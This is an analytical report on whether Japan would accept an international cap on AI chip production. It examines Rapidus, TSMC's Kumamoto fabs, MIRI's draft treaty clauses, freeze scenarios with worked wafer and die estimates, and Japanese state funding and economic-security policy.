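# Would Japan accept a cap on AI chip production? Rapidus, TSMC's Kumamoto plants and the 2023 export controls

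## Background: Japan's lost lead in chips and the idea of a production cap

A production cap on AI chips is an internationally agreed limit on the number made worldwide, or on the factory capacity for making them. People who want to slow the development of dangerous AI have suggested it because modern AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Japan would be an unusual party to such an agreement. Its firms sold half the world's chips in the late 1980s, stopped trying to make the most advanced ones around 2010, and are now attempting to return with trillions of yen in government support. A limit set today would apply before the country's new factories have achieved much.

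### How a chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying electrical switches called transistors, billions of them on an advanced chip. Logic chips calculate and memory chips hold data. Engineers first design a logic chip by laying out its circuits in software, following a manufacturer's process design kit (PDK), the files and rules that describe what its process can produce. A design made for one company's process must be adapted before another company can manufacture it.

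The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A wafer is a thin disc, usually 300 millimetres across, with room for several dozen very large chips or many hundreds of small ones. Machines in the fab lay a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project the circuit pattern onto the coating and etch the pattern into the film. They repeat these steps layer by layer for weeks or months. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers the fab begins processing each month, and a limit on capacity would probably use the same unit.

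Lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, largely determines how fine the circuit can be. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that use it. Each machine reportedly costs ¥20 billion to ¥30 billion (Akabane 2026, *Japan’s Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*).

After the fab has finished a wafer, workers usually test it at another plant, cut it into separate chips and package them, which means mounting each chip in a housing with the connections it needs. This stage matters a good deal for AI accelerators, which are chips built to do the huge numbers of simple, simultaneous calculations involved in training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. Ordinary memory cannot supply data fast enough for the processor, so most accelerators have high-bandwidth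 memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. Making an accelerator therefore requires an advanced logic fab, a supply of HBM and a packaging line that can join the processor and memory, and a shortage of any one of them holds up the whole product.

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations called nodes and name them in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a newer process, with more transistors in the same area and less power for each calculation. The number is now a convention and matches no particular measurement. It once roughly matched the size of the smallest feature on the chip, which is how *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) defines the node. In 2026 the leading edge, meaning the most advanced process in volume production, is the 2-nanometre node.

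### How Japan fell behind

The standard figures for Japan's decline come from its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the country's chip policy. METI's *半導体戦略（概略）* (2021), an outline of its semiconductor strategy, puts Japanese firms' share of world chip sales at 50.3% in 1988 and 10.0% in 2019. Six of the ten largest sellers in 1992 were Japanese, with NEC second and Toshiba third. By 2019 the only Japanese firm in the top ten was the memory maker Kioxia, in ninth place. The ministry's chart extended the line into the future, falling almost to zero, with a question mark and an exclamation mark beside it. The share has since fallen to 7%, according to the latest figures in METI's strategy paper *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性* (2025).

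In these percentages, METI credits a chip to the company that sells it, wherever the factory is. Memory from the Hiroshima plant that the American firm Micron took over in 2013 counts as American, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is missing from the 2019 ranking because it makes chips that other companies sell. Japan never stopped producing chips in quantity. The Japan Times (2021) counted 84 chip factories in the country, more than anywhere else, although they made too few high-end products and Japan imported 64% of the semiconductors it used. Japan's losses were in memory and advanced logic.

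Japan's strength in memory chips was DRAM, the working memory of computers. Estimates of Japanese firms' peak share of the world DRAM market range from about half in the mid-1980s (Akabane) to roughly 80% in 1987 (Negrine and colleagues). Japanese firms made very reliable memory for mainframes. When personal computers took over in the 1990s, buyers cared more about price, and Samsung and other Korean firms undercut them. Other things had already weakened the Japanese producers: the yen rose steeply after 1985, the 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement set minimum prices for their exports, and the collapse of the country's asset bubble left them short of money for new plants. NEC and Toshiba left the DRAM business in 2001. Elpida, which had combined the memory divisions of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it.

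The loss of advanced logic bears more directly on a production cap, since the processor in an AI accelerator is a logic chip. Until the 1980s most chip companies both designed and made their own products. TSMC, which opened in 1987, was a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its customers could be "fabless", meaning they designed chips without owning a factory. Each new generation of equipment cost more than the last, which increased the foundry's advantage. A company that made only its own chips had to recover the cost from its own sales, whereas a foundry could spread it over orders from designers worldwide and put the proceeds into the next generation. By 2008, TSMC had half of the world foundry market, according to METI's figures.

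Japanese firms mostly kept design and manufacture together. Their chip divisions sat inside large electronics groups, and METI blames the difficulty of carving out and merging those divisions, weak demand at home for computing, and a habit of trying to develop everything within Japan. Some firms also made chips under contract. According to Negrine and colleagues, these firms asked for detailed knowledge of the products they were to make, and designers feared that the firms would copy them. TSMC's charter barred it from selling chips under its own name, so it could not compete with its customers.

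By about 2010 Japan's big logic makers were giving up on building the next node themselves. Fujitsu turned to TSMC to produce its 40-nanometre chips, according to the trade notice *Fujitsu Microelectronics and TSMC to collaborate on leading edge process technology* (2009). Toshiba announced that from fiscal 2011 it would send more of its most advanced products, including 40-nanometre chips, to outside foundries (LaPedus, *Toshiba's logic unit goes fab lite*, 2010). Panasonic went one step further and had a 32-nanometre line in Toyama Prefecture in 2010, but it sold the plant to an Israeli company in 2014. Renesas, the main surviving maker of logic chips, still has nothing finer than 40 nanometres in its own fabs and, Akabane believes, buys finer chips from other manufacturers. So apart from the Panasonic line, Japanese development of advanced logic stopped at 40 nanometres. *Japan Seeks to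 Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry* (2023), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the country about ten years behind TSMC and Samsung.

Counting nodes understates the gap, because the transistor has changed shape twice since then. At 40 nanometres it lies flat on the silicon. From the 22- and 16-nanometre generations onward, manufacturers stood the part that carries current on edge, like a fin, to control the current better, and at 2 nanometres they wrap the gate all the way round that part. Japan never mass-produced the fin design. METI's *Beyond 2nmの次世代半導体の確保* (2024) treats the switch to the newest shape, which every manufacturer has to learn afresh, as the country's "last chance" to re-enter.

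Most of that hope rests on two projects. In Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, a TSMC subsidiary part-owned by Sony, Denso and Toyota has made chips at 12 to 28 nanometres since late 2024, and TSMC plans a more advanced fab next door. In Hokkaido, in the far north, the start-up Rapidus is preparing to make 2-nanometre chips for other companies, using technology from IBM. Its president said in November 2026 that volume production would begin between the end of 2027 and early 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026). In March 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's administration set a target of ¥15 trillion in sales of Japanese-made chips by 2030 and eight times the 2020 level by 2040, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan aims to sell 8 times more chips in 2040 as in 2020* (2026).

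### Why anyone would cap chip output

The case for a cap starts from the quantity of arithmetic that goes into an AI system. Developers train a large model by running thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months. The computation they can bring to bear is, roughly,

$$C \approx N \times s \times u \times t,$$

where N is the number of accelerators, s the speed of each, u the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and t the running time. Whoever limits N limits the scale of what developers can train, and also how many copies of a finished model they can run.

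Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas software and research ideas cost almost nothing to copy and are hard to find. Chips are also hard to make secretly or cheaply. METI estimated in 2021 that one advanced fab takes ¥500 billion to ¥1 trillion of investment. Negrine and colleagues name only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to manufacture at 3 and 2 nanometres on a commercial scale. According to METI's 2025 figures, TSMC has 65.5% of the foundry market and Samsung, in second place, has 7%, while SK hynix, Micron and Samsung supply all HBM. ASML has a monopoly on the EUV machines that the logic makers use. Unlike an agreement about software, one that bound a handful of chip companies and the governments over them would cover nearly all the world's AI chips.

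A production cap would slow the growth of AI computing, perhaps by a lot, but would not stop AI progress by itself. It doesn't affect existing accelerators, and the world's stock would keep growing until old chips were retired as fast as new ones were made. Designers can also make each chip faster, and researchers can find ways to train equally good models with less computation, which the formula doesn't account for.

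A production cap would also require a definition of an AI chip, which is difficult to set for a company like Rapidus. It plans two process design kits (PDKs) for the same 2-nanometre process, one for standard chips aimed at cars and robots and the other for high-performance chips aimed at AI data centres. A cap on finished accelerators would affect only the high-performance chips, while a cap on leading-edge wafer starts would limit the whole factory, including its output of chips for cars.

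The baseline of a cap matters as much as its definition. The simplest cap to negotiate is probably a freeze, which fixes each country or factory at its output on a chosen date. Taiwan would give up growth under a freeze, but a country that has begun to build capacity and has little or no output on that date could have to give up the industry. Japan is close to that position in leading-edge chips. METI's list of foundries and their market shares has a dash for Rapidus in place of a number. Rapidus's AI data-centre chips will not reach full-scale production until fiscal 2028 or later, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Nikkei Asia report from early December 2026.

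As of that month, no government appears to have proposed a production cap on AI chips, and no Japanese official seems to have publicly supported or opposed one. The export controls that the United States, Japan and others already apply restrict who may buy chips or chipmaking equipment, but they don't limit how many chips the world makes. Any prediction of Tokyo's response to a cap therefore has to be inferred from what it has spent, signed and accepted in related cases, and reasonable people can draw different conclusions from that evidence.

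One view is that Tokyo would refuse a cap because it regards a domestic supply of advanced chips as a matter of national security, and a freeze would shut Japan out of making them just as its spending was starting to produce results. Another is that Japan would lose little by accepting, since Rapidus may never sell many leading-edge chips and the country earns most of its semiconductor income from other parts of the industry. A third is that Tokyo would do as Washington does, regardless of its own interests.

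## What a production cap would forbid a new entrant to do

The fullest published draft of an agreement that could limit AI chip output is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. The draft would require members to ban any AI training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Inspectors could check such a ban only if they knew where the world's AI chips were, so several articles regulate the factories that make the chips,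 and these are the articles that would matter to Rapidus.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first two members, and it could adopt new measures only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. Japan could join the agreement as an ordinary member but would have no vote on the council at the start. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit states with particular leverage over AI development.

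The draft leaves the exact definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip factory to future annexes, so applying it to Rapidus takes some interpretation.

### MIRI's clauses applied to Rapidus

Under Article VI(2), a factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output, and it could resume once the Technical Body accepted the monitoring. Inspectors would follow the chips from fabrication of processors and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly to the data centre. For Rapidus, this looks more like a burden than a prohibition. The company has a single fab, at Chitose in Hokkaido, and could make it easy to inspect before volume production begins. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, it also intends to process wafers one at a time and keep data on each. Inspectors could use those records to account for every wafer. Customers might still object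 to foreign officials working near their designs.

Article VI(4)(b) is much more serious for a company that is still equipping its fab. Members could trade finished AI chips with a presumption of approval, but each sale or transfer of the machines that make them would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the receiving country diverts the machines or leaves the agreement. Rapidus received Japan's first mass-production EUV machine in December 2024. To reach its planned volume, it will presumably need several more, along with many other tools, and China could block any of these purchases.

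The wording covers transfers within a member country as well as between members, so a Japanese toolmaker would need permission from Washington and Beijing to sell to Rapidus. On a literal reading, the Japanese government would also need permission to supply the company. A state agency called NEDO owns Rapidus's present buildings and equipment, and Tom's Hardware reports that the government plans to build more in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and hand them to the company in exchange for shares. Handing over machines might count as a transfer even if they were already in Chitose.

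Scher and colleagues are stricter on equipment than on chips because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a production line can make new chips for many. They particularly worry that a country will join, build up an AI chip industry while it is a member, and then withdraw. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says a departing member would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to keep it from pursuing superintelligence. Still, a working fab and the people who know how to run it are hard to take back. The argument applies most strongly to a latecomer. TSMC's fabs already exist, so the council could only prevent additions to them, whereas nearly all of Rapidus's planned capacity is an addition.

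Rapidus may have a way round the equipment clause. Under Article VI(6), equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips moves freely between members. The same EUV machine can print either kind, so its legal treatment would depend on what Rapidus undertook to make. The company could promise to make only processors for cars, robots and general computing, and accept inspections to prove it. It would then lose some of the customers it has come closest to winning. Tom's Hardware lists two signed design partnerships, with Tenstorrent and Esperanto, which both design AI chips. An annex might exempt their small, energy-saving designs, but the draft's general definition of an AI chip includes specialised chips for running models as well as for training them.

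Only Article VI(7) is a production cap in the strict sense, and it is optional. The Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", with room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion" in approved uses. Replacement is a smaller allowance than it sounds. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data from a research group that tracks computing trends, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If annual sales grow by a factor g and every chip lasts L years, then keeping the world's stock constant takes average yearly production equal to a fraction r of the latest year's sales, where

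$$r = \frac{1}{L}\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{g^{L-1}}\right).$$

With g at 2.5 and a chip life of five years, r is about 0.33. A cap that allowed only replacement would therefore cut world output of AI computing power to roughly a third of today's level, and even a generous reading of "modest expansion" would probably leave existing fabs with spare capacity. Nobody would need a new fab in Hokkaido to supply the permitted chips. The article contains no rule for dividing the total among countries.

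Article VIII(1)(c) restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips. The Technical Body would sort such research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that members must prohibit. Work on Rapidus's 2-nanometre process might be allowed, since TSMC and Samsung have made 2-nanometre chips in volume since 2025 and Rapidus would only be catching up. Its 1.4-nanometre process is more likely to be prohibited. Rapidus plans to begin developing that process in 2026, start building a fab for it in 2027 and reach mass production around 2029. If the Technical Body prohibited that work, Article VIII(4) would also forbid other members to fund, host or teach it. Rapidus relies on such help. It sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn the 2-nanometre process alongside IBM's engineers, and it is relying on the Belgian research institute imec for 1.4 nanometres.

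The research clause might also help a latecomer. TSMC is about two years ahead of Rapidus, and a leader normally keeps such a lead by moving to the next node while others are learning the last one. A ban on new nodes would keep TSMC at its current one. If Rapidus could keep improving its 2-nanometre process in the meantime, it might catch up, which it would otherwise struggle to do. But it would benefit little commercially if the equipment clause kept it from adding machines.

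### A total ban on new AI chips

Scher and colleagues also discuss banning the production of new AI chips, in case inspectors could not monitor factories or stop smuggling. A ban would leave smugglers no new chips to divert. Combined with the destruction of existing chips, it would also lengthen breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a country needs to build something forbidden once it decides to cheat. If the world dismantled its chip factories too, they think a cheating country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They still prefer monitored production, because AI chips have safe uses and tracking them looks feasible. Even under a ban, inspectors would need to visit chip factories to confirm that they made only other kinds of chip.

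A total ban would be harsh for Japan, but it would treat TSMC and Rapidus more evenly than a freeze would. TSMC would lose an enormous business and Rapidus would lose the one it hopes to build, though both could still make chips for cars and phones. A freeze at present output would let TSMC keep its business. A ban would be less even-handed towards countries that use AI chips, because it would leave the existing chips where they are. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Japan would share the remaining 18% with all other countries and could increase its share only by buying used chips.

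### What other proposals would limit

Most of the other proposals published in 2026 would track chips without limiting how many the world makes. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, would follow production closely so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would track every new chip, halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, and by default bar sending chipmaking equipment outside the agreement. Its worst case is a stop to all new chip production, which is unlikely to be needed because so few companies make AI chips that inspectors should be able to watch them all. A successful Rapidus would make this slightly harder by adding another company to watch.

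In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario also known as Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, mainly by slowing research on algorithms. The amount of computing hardware keeps growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends this growth, arguing that more computing power is good when governments are coordinating, provided they prepare for the deal to break down. Such a plan would pose little threat to Rapidus, since a tracked fab could expand. Consumer chips are the exception. If their production were heading for about twice today's level, the options under Plan A would include redesigning them so that nobody could train AI on them, or a cap-and-trade system, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under cap-and-trade, governments fix a total and producers buy and sell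 rights to parts of it.

In the online discussion after the scenario's release, one of its contributors proposed something closer to a production cap. In this variant, "Plan A*", research on algorithms would continue and governments would slow AI by heavily restricting the supply of computing power. The contributor thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years, but did not specify the restrictions. The older term "compute cap" can be confused with a production cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, which would limit training but not chip output.

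The length of a cap would matter a good deal to Rapidus, which has expensive machines and no revenue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that restrictions would eventually end under most proposals, though the conditions for ending them remain unclear. MIRI's team allows for restrictions that last decades. Rapidus hopes to make an operating profit around fiscal 2030, and even a five-year freeze could take up much of the useful life of the equipment it is buying now.

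### Five ways to write a cap

No proposal contains a complete production cap, so negotiators would have to choose what to count. The table compares five options, assuming each took effect at the end of 2026.

| Design | What Rapidus could do | What an established producer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on output | Nothing beyond the small output of its pilot line | Continue at present volume without growing |
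| Freeze on fab capacity | Use the machines already in the fab | Continue, and still get more good chips from each wafer |
| Limit on AI accelerators only | Make chips for cars, robots and general computing; make accelerators only if the limit leaves room for producers with no past output | Continue making accelerators and expand in other chips |
| Limit on new equipment | Run what it has, without completing its expansion | Run at full volume, with possible trouble replacing worn machines |
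| Ceiling with room reserved for entrants | Build up to the reserved amount | Give up some growth, or some output if the total is fixed |

A latecomer would be much better off under a freeze on capacity than a freeze on output, because a company installs machines long before it sells chips in volume, and a capacity freeze would count those machines. It would also let the newcomer increase output by improving its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. New processes usually begin with a poor yield, and a fab that raised its yield from 50% to 80% would get 60% more good chips from the same number of wafers. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count machines on order or a half-built clean room. Counting them would encourage governments to order as much as they could before the cutoff date.

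A limit on accelerators alone would restrict the fab least, but it would require the most work from inspectors, who would have to check what the fab was printing as well as how many wafers went in. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable, since today's AI chips can be recognised by their large HBM capacity and their circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. It is less certain that Rapidus could fill the fab with other products. The company was in talks with more than 60 companies in early 2026, but Tom's Hardware found none that had committed to a volume order for any kind of chip.

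A limit on new equipment would be the easiest to enforce at the leading edge, where every producer needs EUV machines from ASML. Of the five kinds of cap, only an immediate freeze on output would favor incumbents more. TSMC could keep its existing lines full, because the limit would restrict only expansion, which is most of Rapidus's business plan. Japan's toolmakers would also lose sales.

Only the design with reserved room deliberately lets a newcomer in, and its value would depend on the terms. Countries might receive fixed, unequal shares, as they did for warships under the Washington naval treaty of 1922. If the reserve had an expiry date, Rapidus could forfeit its place by falling behind schedule. A tradable reserve would be safer for Japan, because Rapidus could use the allowance if it succeeded, and Tokyo could sell it to another producer and recover some of its money if Rapidus failed.

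### A freeze in 2026, 2028 and 2029

Rapidus's own plan shows how much the date of a freeze would matter. The company expects to begin at about 6,000 wafer starts per month in the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, and to reach about 25,000 within the first year of production. To turn wafers into chips, suppose that each wafer has room for 60 large dies (a die is one chip's worth of silicon), that half of them work, and that Rapidus devotes every wafer to AI accelerators. With W wafer starts a month, n dies per wafer and yield y, the number of good dies in a year is

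$$D = 12 \times W \times n \times y.$$

At 6,000 wafer starts this gives 12 × 6,000 × 60 × 0.5, or about 2.2 million dies, and at 25,000 it gives 9 million. Rapidus has not published a yield figure, so the 50% is an assumption, and the results rise or fall in proportion to it.

| Date of the freeze | Rapidus's position, if it keeps to its plan | Wafer starts per month under the freeze | Most good accelerator dies per year |
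|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Pilot line, no volume production | About 0 | About 0 |
| March 2028 | Production has just begun | 6,000 | 2.2 million |
| Early 2029 | First expansion complete | 25,000 | 9 million |

These figures assume that the freeze fixes the current monthly rate. Negotiators might prefer to use output over the previous twelve months, which is harder to inflate just before the deadline. If Rapidus began production in January 2028, it would have started only 18,000 wafers by the end of March, an average of 1,500 a month over the year. Its allowance would then fall to about 540,000 dies. A freeze on accelerators alone in March 2028 might give it almost nothing, since its AI data-centre chips are due later. If the schedule slipped by a year, a freeze in early 2029 would hold the company to 6,000 wafers a month instead of 25,000.

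Tom's Hardware points out that an underused fab carries the same fixed depreciation as a full one. If a cap held production at 6,000 wafer starts a month, Rapidus would have to spread that depreciation over 24% of its planned wafers, so the fixed cost of each would be a little over four times as high. For illustration, if buildings and machines cost ¥2 trillion and Rapidus writes them off evenly over five years, depreciation is ¥400 billion a year. That is about ¥1.3 million ($8,500) a wafer at 25,000 wafer starts a month, and about ¥5.6 million ($35,000) at 6,000. For comparison, Epoch AI puts TSMC's price for a finished 3-nanometre wafer at around $20,000.

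The real penalty might be smaller. Rapidus could cancel machines it had not yet received, and a worldwide cap would make AI chips scarcer and more expensive, which would help any company still allowed to make them. Under a tight cap, a small allowance could be worth more than the same output is worth today, but Rapidus would gain nothing from the higher prices if its allowance were zero.

Rapidus's plans look small compared with the industry's total wafer supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced about 445,000 wafers at 3 nanometres and 640,000 at 5 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 360,000 a month in total. Rapidus's planned 6,000 wafers a month would equal 1.7% of that, and 25,000 a month would equal about 7%.

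They look much larger beside the output of AI chips, because phones and other products use many of those wafers. AI chip output is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so the total was about 4.5 million. If that total grew 2.5 times a year, it would have reached about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026, or 36 million a year. That is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate of 2 million for Google's chips alone in the same quarter, although many of the underlying figures in its *AI Chip Sales* have error ranges that span a factor of two.

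An H100 contains one large die, and a 2-nanometre Rapidus die should do more work than an H100. Even if it only matched the H100, 2.2 million dies would equal 6% of the world's current AI computing output and 9 million would equal 25%. Rapidus is very unlikely to make that many, because it would have to give up every other product and would need advanced packaging for every die, along with HBM, which was in short supply in 2025.

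Even so, the 25% would matter in a negotiation over a freeze in 2026, because other governments would have to consider how much production an exemption for Rapidus's full plan might allow. Without a cap, the same 9 million dies would equal only about 3% of the world's output by the end of 2028, if that output kept growing at its recent pace.

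## The view that Tokyo would refuse: advanced chips as economic security

People who expect Japan to refuse a production cap can cite its ministers' statements about Rapidus. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called it "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail" in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). An earlier minister, Ken Saito, described the company's 2-nanometre chips as "important strategic goods from the viewpoint of economic security" in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024). Economic security means protecting a country's access to essential goods and technology against war, embargo or pressure from another state. Japan passed its first law on the subject in 2022. Both ministers were explaining public support for Rapidus and did not discuss a cap, so those who expect a refusal are inferring it from how important the ministers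 considered the company.

### Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips

The security case is mostly about where advanced chips are made. In 2022 only Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and Ireland made logic chips at 9 nanometres or finer, according to METI, and about 60% came from Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could cut off most of the world's advanced processors within days, and Japan has no fab that could replace any of them.

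Packaging and assembly are concentrated in the same way. The electronics industry association JEITA estimated in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2023年版* (2023) that Taiwanese firms had 60% to 80% each of advanced foundry work, contract packaging and contract assembly of electronic products. A Japanese company that found another fab in a crisis might therefore have nobody to package its chips. JEITA warned in the next edition, *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2024年版* (2024), that an emergency around Taiwan or the Korean peninsula would hit every industry, and it compared chips to oil, the strategic material of the Pacific War. The comparison is pointed because Japan went to war in 1941 partly over an American oil embargo.

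METI used similar language after Russia invaded Ukraine, describing economic security risks in its June 2023 strategy as a crisis close at hand and no longer theoretical. In January and February 2026, China announced export controls aimed only at Japan, and it put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on a control list and 20 more on a watch list. Akazawa called the measures unacceptable and promised supply chains that do not rely too much on any one country. Under MIRI's draft agreement, China could block Rapidus's purchases of machines. It is hard to imagine a Japanese cabinet agreeing to that so soon after protesting against Chinese export controls.

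The industrial argument is that Japanese firms will need advanced chips for products they have yet to build. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then industry minister, told The Japan Times (2023) that Japan had to make such chips at home if it was to excel in AI and self-driving cars. The public argument about defence is less developed. A 2023 METI slide lists advanced defence systems among the uses of a domestic computing base, along with self-driving vehicles, robots and finance. Kazumi Nishikawa, a senior METI official, went a little further in *Japan's Economic Security and Strategic Technology Policy* (2025), an interview with the political scientist Harukata Takenaka. Nishikawa said that AI has major military implications and noted that some Americans compare the race for superintelligence to the Manhattan Project. He used the comparison to explain why Japan needs an economic security policy, though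 it could equally support a treaty.

A freeze would preserve the concentration that worries METI and halt the alternative that Japan is paying for.

### Higashi's "last opportunity"

Tetsuro Higashi, the chairman of Rapidus and a former president of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, argues that Japan cannot put off relaunching a competitive chip industry. In a May 2024 interview with the news agency AFP, published by Taipei Times, he said this could be the country's "last opportunity" to do so. He said Japan was more than a decade behind its rivals and expected demand for advanced, energy-saving chips to take off around 2027. In its 2024 paper, JEITA identified three trends in Japan's favour that it thought would last only until 2030: foreign governments that want a safer source of chips, a shift in technology towards joining several small chips in one package, and new business models in a growing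 market.

If Higashi and JEITA are right, a five-year freeze would set Japan back much more than five years, so Tokyo could hardly treat it as a postponement. During the freeze, Rapidus's engineers would gradually leave, its machines would age and its potential customers would commit to TSMC.

But the opportunity is closing because competitors keep moving to newer nodes, and a cap that also barred new nodes would hold them back too. Higashi's argument is much stronger against a cap that limited the number of chips but let TSMC keep advancing.

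Higashi also has an obvious interest in the matter. Before becoming chairman of Rapidus in August 2022, he chaired the panel that drafted METI's chip strategy, as Nishikawa explained to Takenaka in *Japan Bets on Rapidus in Chips Race* (2023). The ministry and the company therefore did not reach the same conclusion independently. Nishikawa denies that METI created Rapidus, and credits Higashi and the company's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, with recruiting its first eight corporate investors. JEITA speaks for an industry that receives subsidies. The argument may still be right, but the agreement among METI, Rapidus and JEITA is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

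### How much money the state has committed

Published totals for public support of Rapidus range from ¥2.4 trillion to ¥3 trillion, mostly because they count different things. The largest item is research money, which METI provides through NEDO, the state agency that owns the present fab. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*, a notice from April 2026, lists the yearly ceilings. They add up to ¥2.354 trillion for fiscal 2022 to 2026, of which about ¥300 billion is for packaging and the rest for making the chips. Actual spending could be lower.

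The government has also bought shares twice, through another state body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The table adds the pieces in order.

| Item | Amount (¥ billion) | Running total (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research support, fiscal 2022–2025 (ceiling) | 1,722.5 | 1,722.5 |
| Research support, fiscal 2026 (ceiling) | 631.5 | 2,354 |
| Shares bought in February 2026 | 100 | 2,454 |
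| Shares bought in June 2026 | 150 | 2,604 |
| Research support under consideration for fiscal 2027 | about 300 | about 2,900 |
| Further shares METI wants to buy, fiscal 2027–2029 | 400 | about 3,300 |

Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gives a total of ¥2.454 trillion after the first share purchase. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) gives ¥2.6 trillion, which includes the second purchase. The often-quoted ¥2.9 trillion also includes research support for fiscal 2027. METI disclosed the funding in the last row only in October 2026, to a council that advises the finance minister, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), and the Diet, Japan's parliament, has yet to approve it.

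The ¥2.6 trillion committed so far is about $17 billion, or roughly ¥21,000 per resident of Japan. Rapidus expects to need more than ¥7 trillion in total. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of the company's approved plan, divides this into just over ¥4 trillion for the 2-nanometre generation and at least ¥3 trillion for later ones. The state is paying for essentially all of the 2-nanometre research. Rapidus hopes to pay for production largely with ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and more than ¥2 trillion in bank loans, some of them state-guaranteed.

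### What the state owns

A production cap would affect the government as an owner as well as a regulator. Through IPA, the government holds a golden share in Rapidus, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. METI's advisory council listed thirteen such decisions in November 2025, including dissolving or merging the company, issuing new shares, and signing or changing important contracts over its core technology. The council's stated purpose was to prevent harm to economic security.

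The state's ordinary voting power is deliberately small. IPA may hold one percentage point more of the votes than the largest private shareholder, which currently gives it 11.5%. The council wanted the state to be the largest shareholder but worried that, if the government appeared to run the company, political and diplomatic disputes could put off customers and lenders. Most of IPA's shares therefore have no vote for now.

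In an emergency, IPA, which holds the state's shares in Rapidus, could vote in proportion to all of them. The council defined an emergency as likely insolvency, the long incapacity of the main managers, or fraud and other serious breaches, in each case after talks with the company have failed to fix the problem. This would give IPA up to 60% of the votes, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026), which is consistent with the state having put in ¥250 billion of roughly ¥425 billion in capital, or 59%. If METI bought another ¥400 billion of shares, the state's stake would rise to about 79% if private investors added nothing, or fall to about 39% if they reached their ¥1 trillion target.

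The plan to exchange new state-built facilities for shares would tie up more public money in Rapidus. The company originally had to buy the NEDO-owned fab by fiscal 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the newer plan, the state would get shares instead of cash, and their value would depend on Rapidus's success. Research money presumably paid for much of the existing equipment, so adding the equipment's value to the ¥2.6 trillion would count some spending twice.

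A freeze would therefore show up as a loss in the state's own accounts. If a treaty stopped Rapidus from selling chips, IPA would presumably have to write down its shares, whereas a research grant is spent whether or not the company succeeds. Rapidus expects positive operating cash flow from about fiscal 2029, an operating profit around fiscal 2030, and positive free cash flow and a stock market listing around fiscal 2031. A freeze before the listing would deprive the state of its main chance to sell shares and recover its money.

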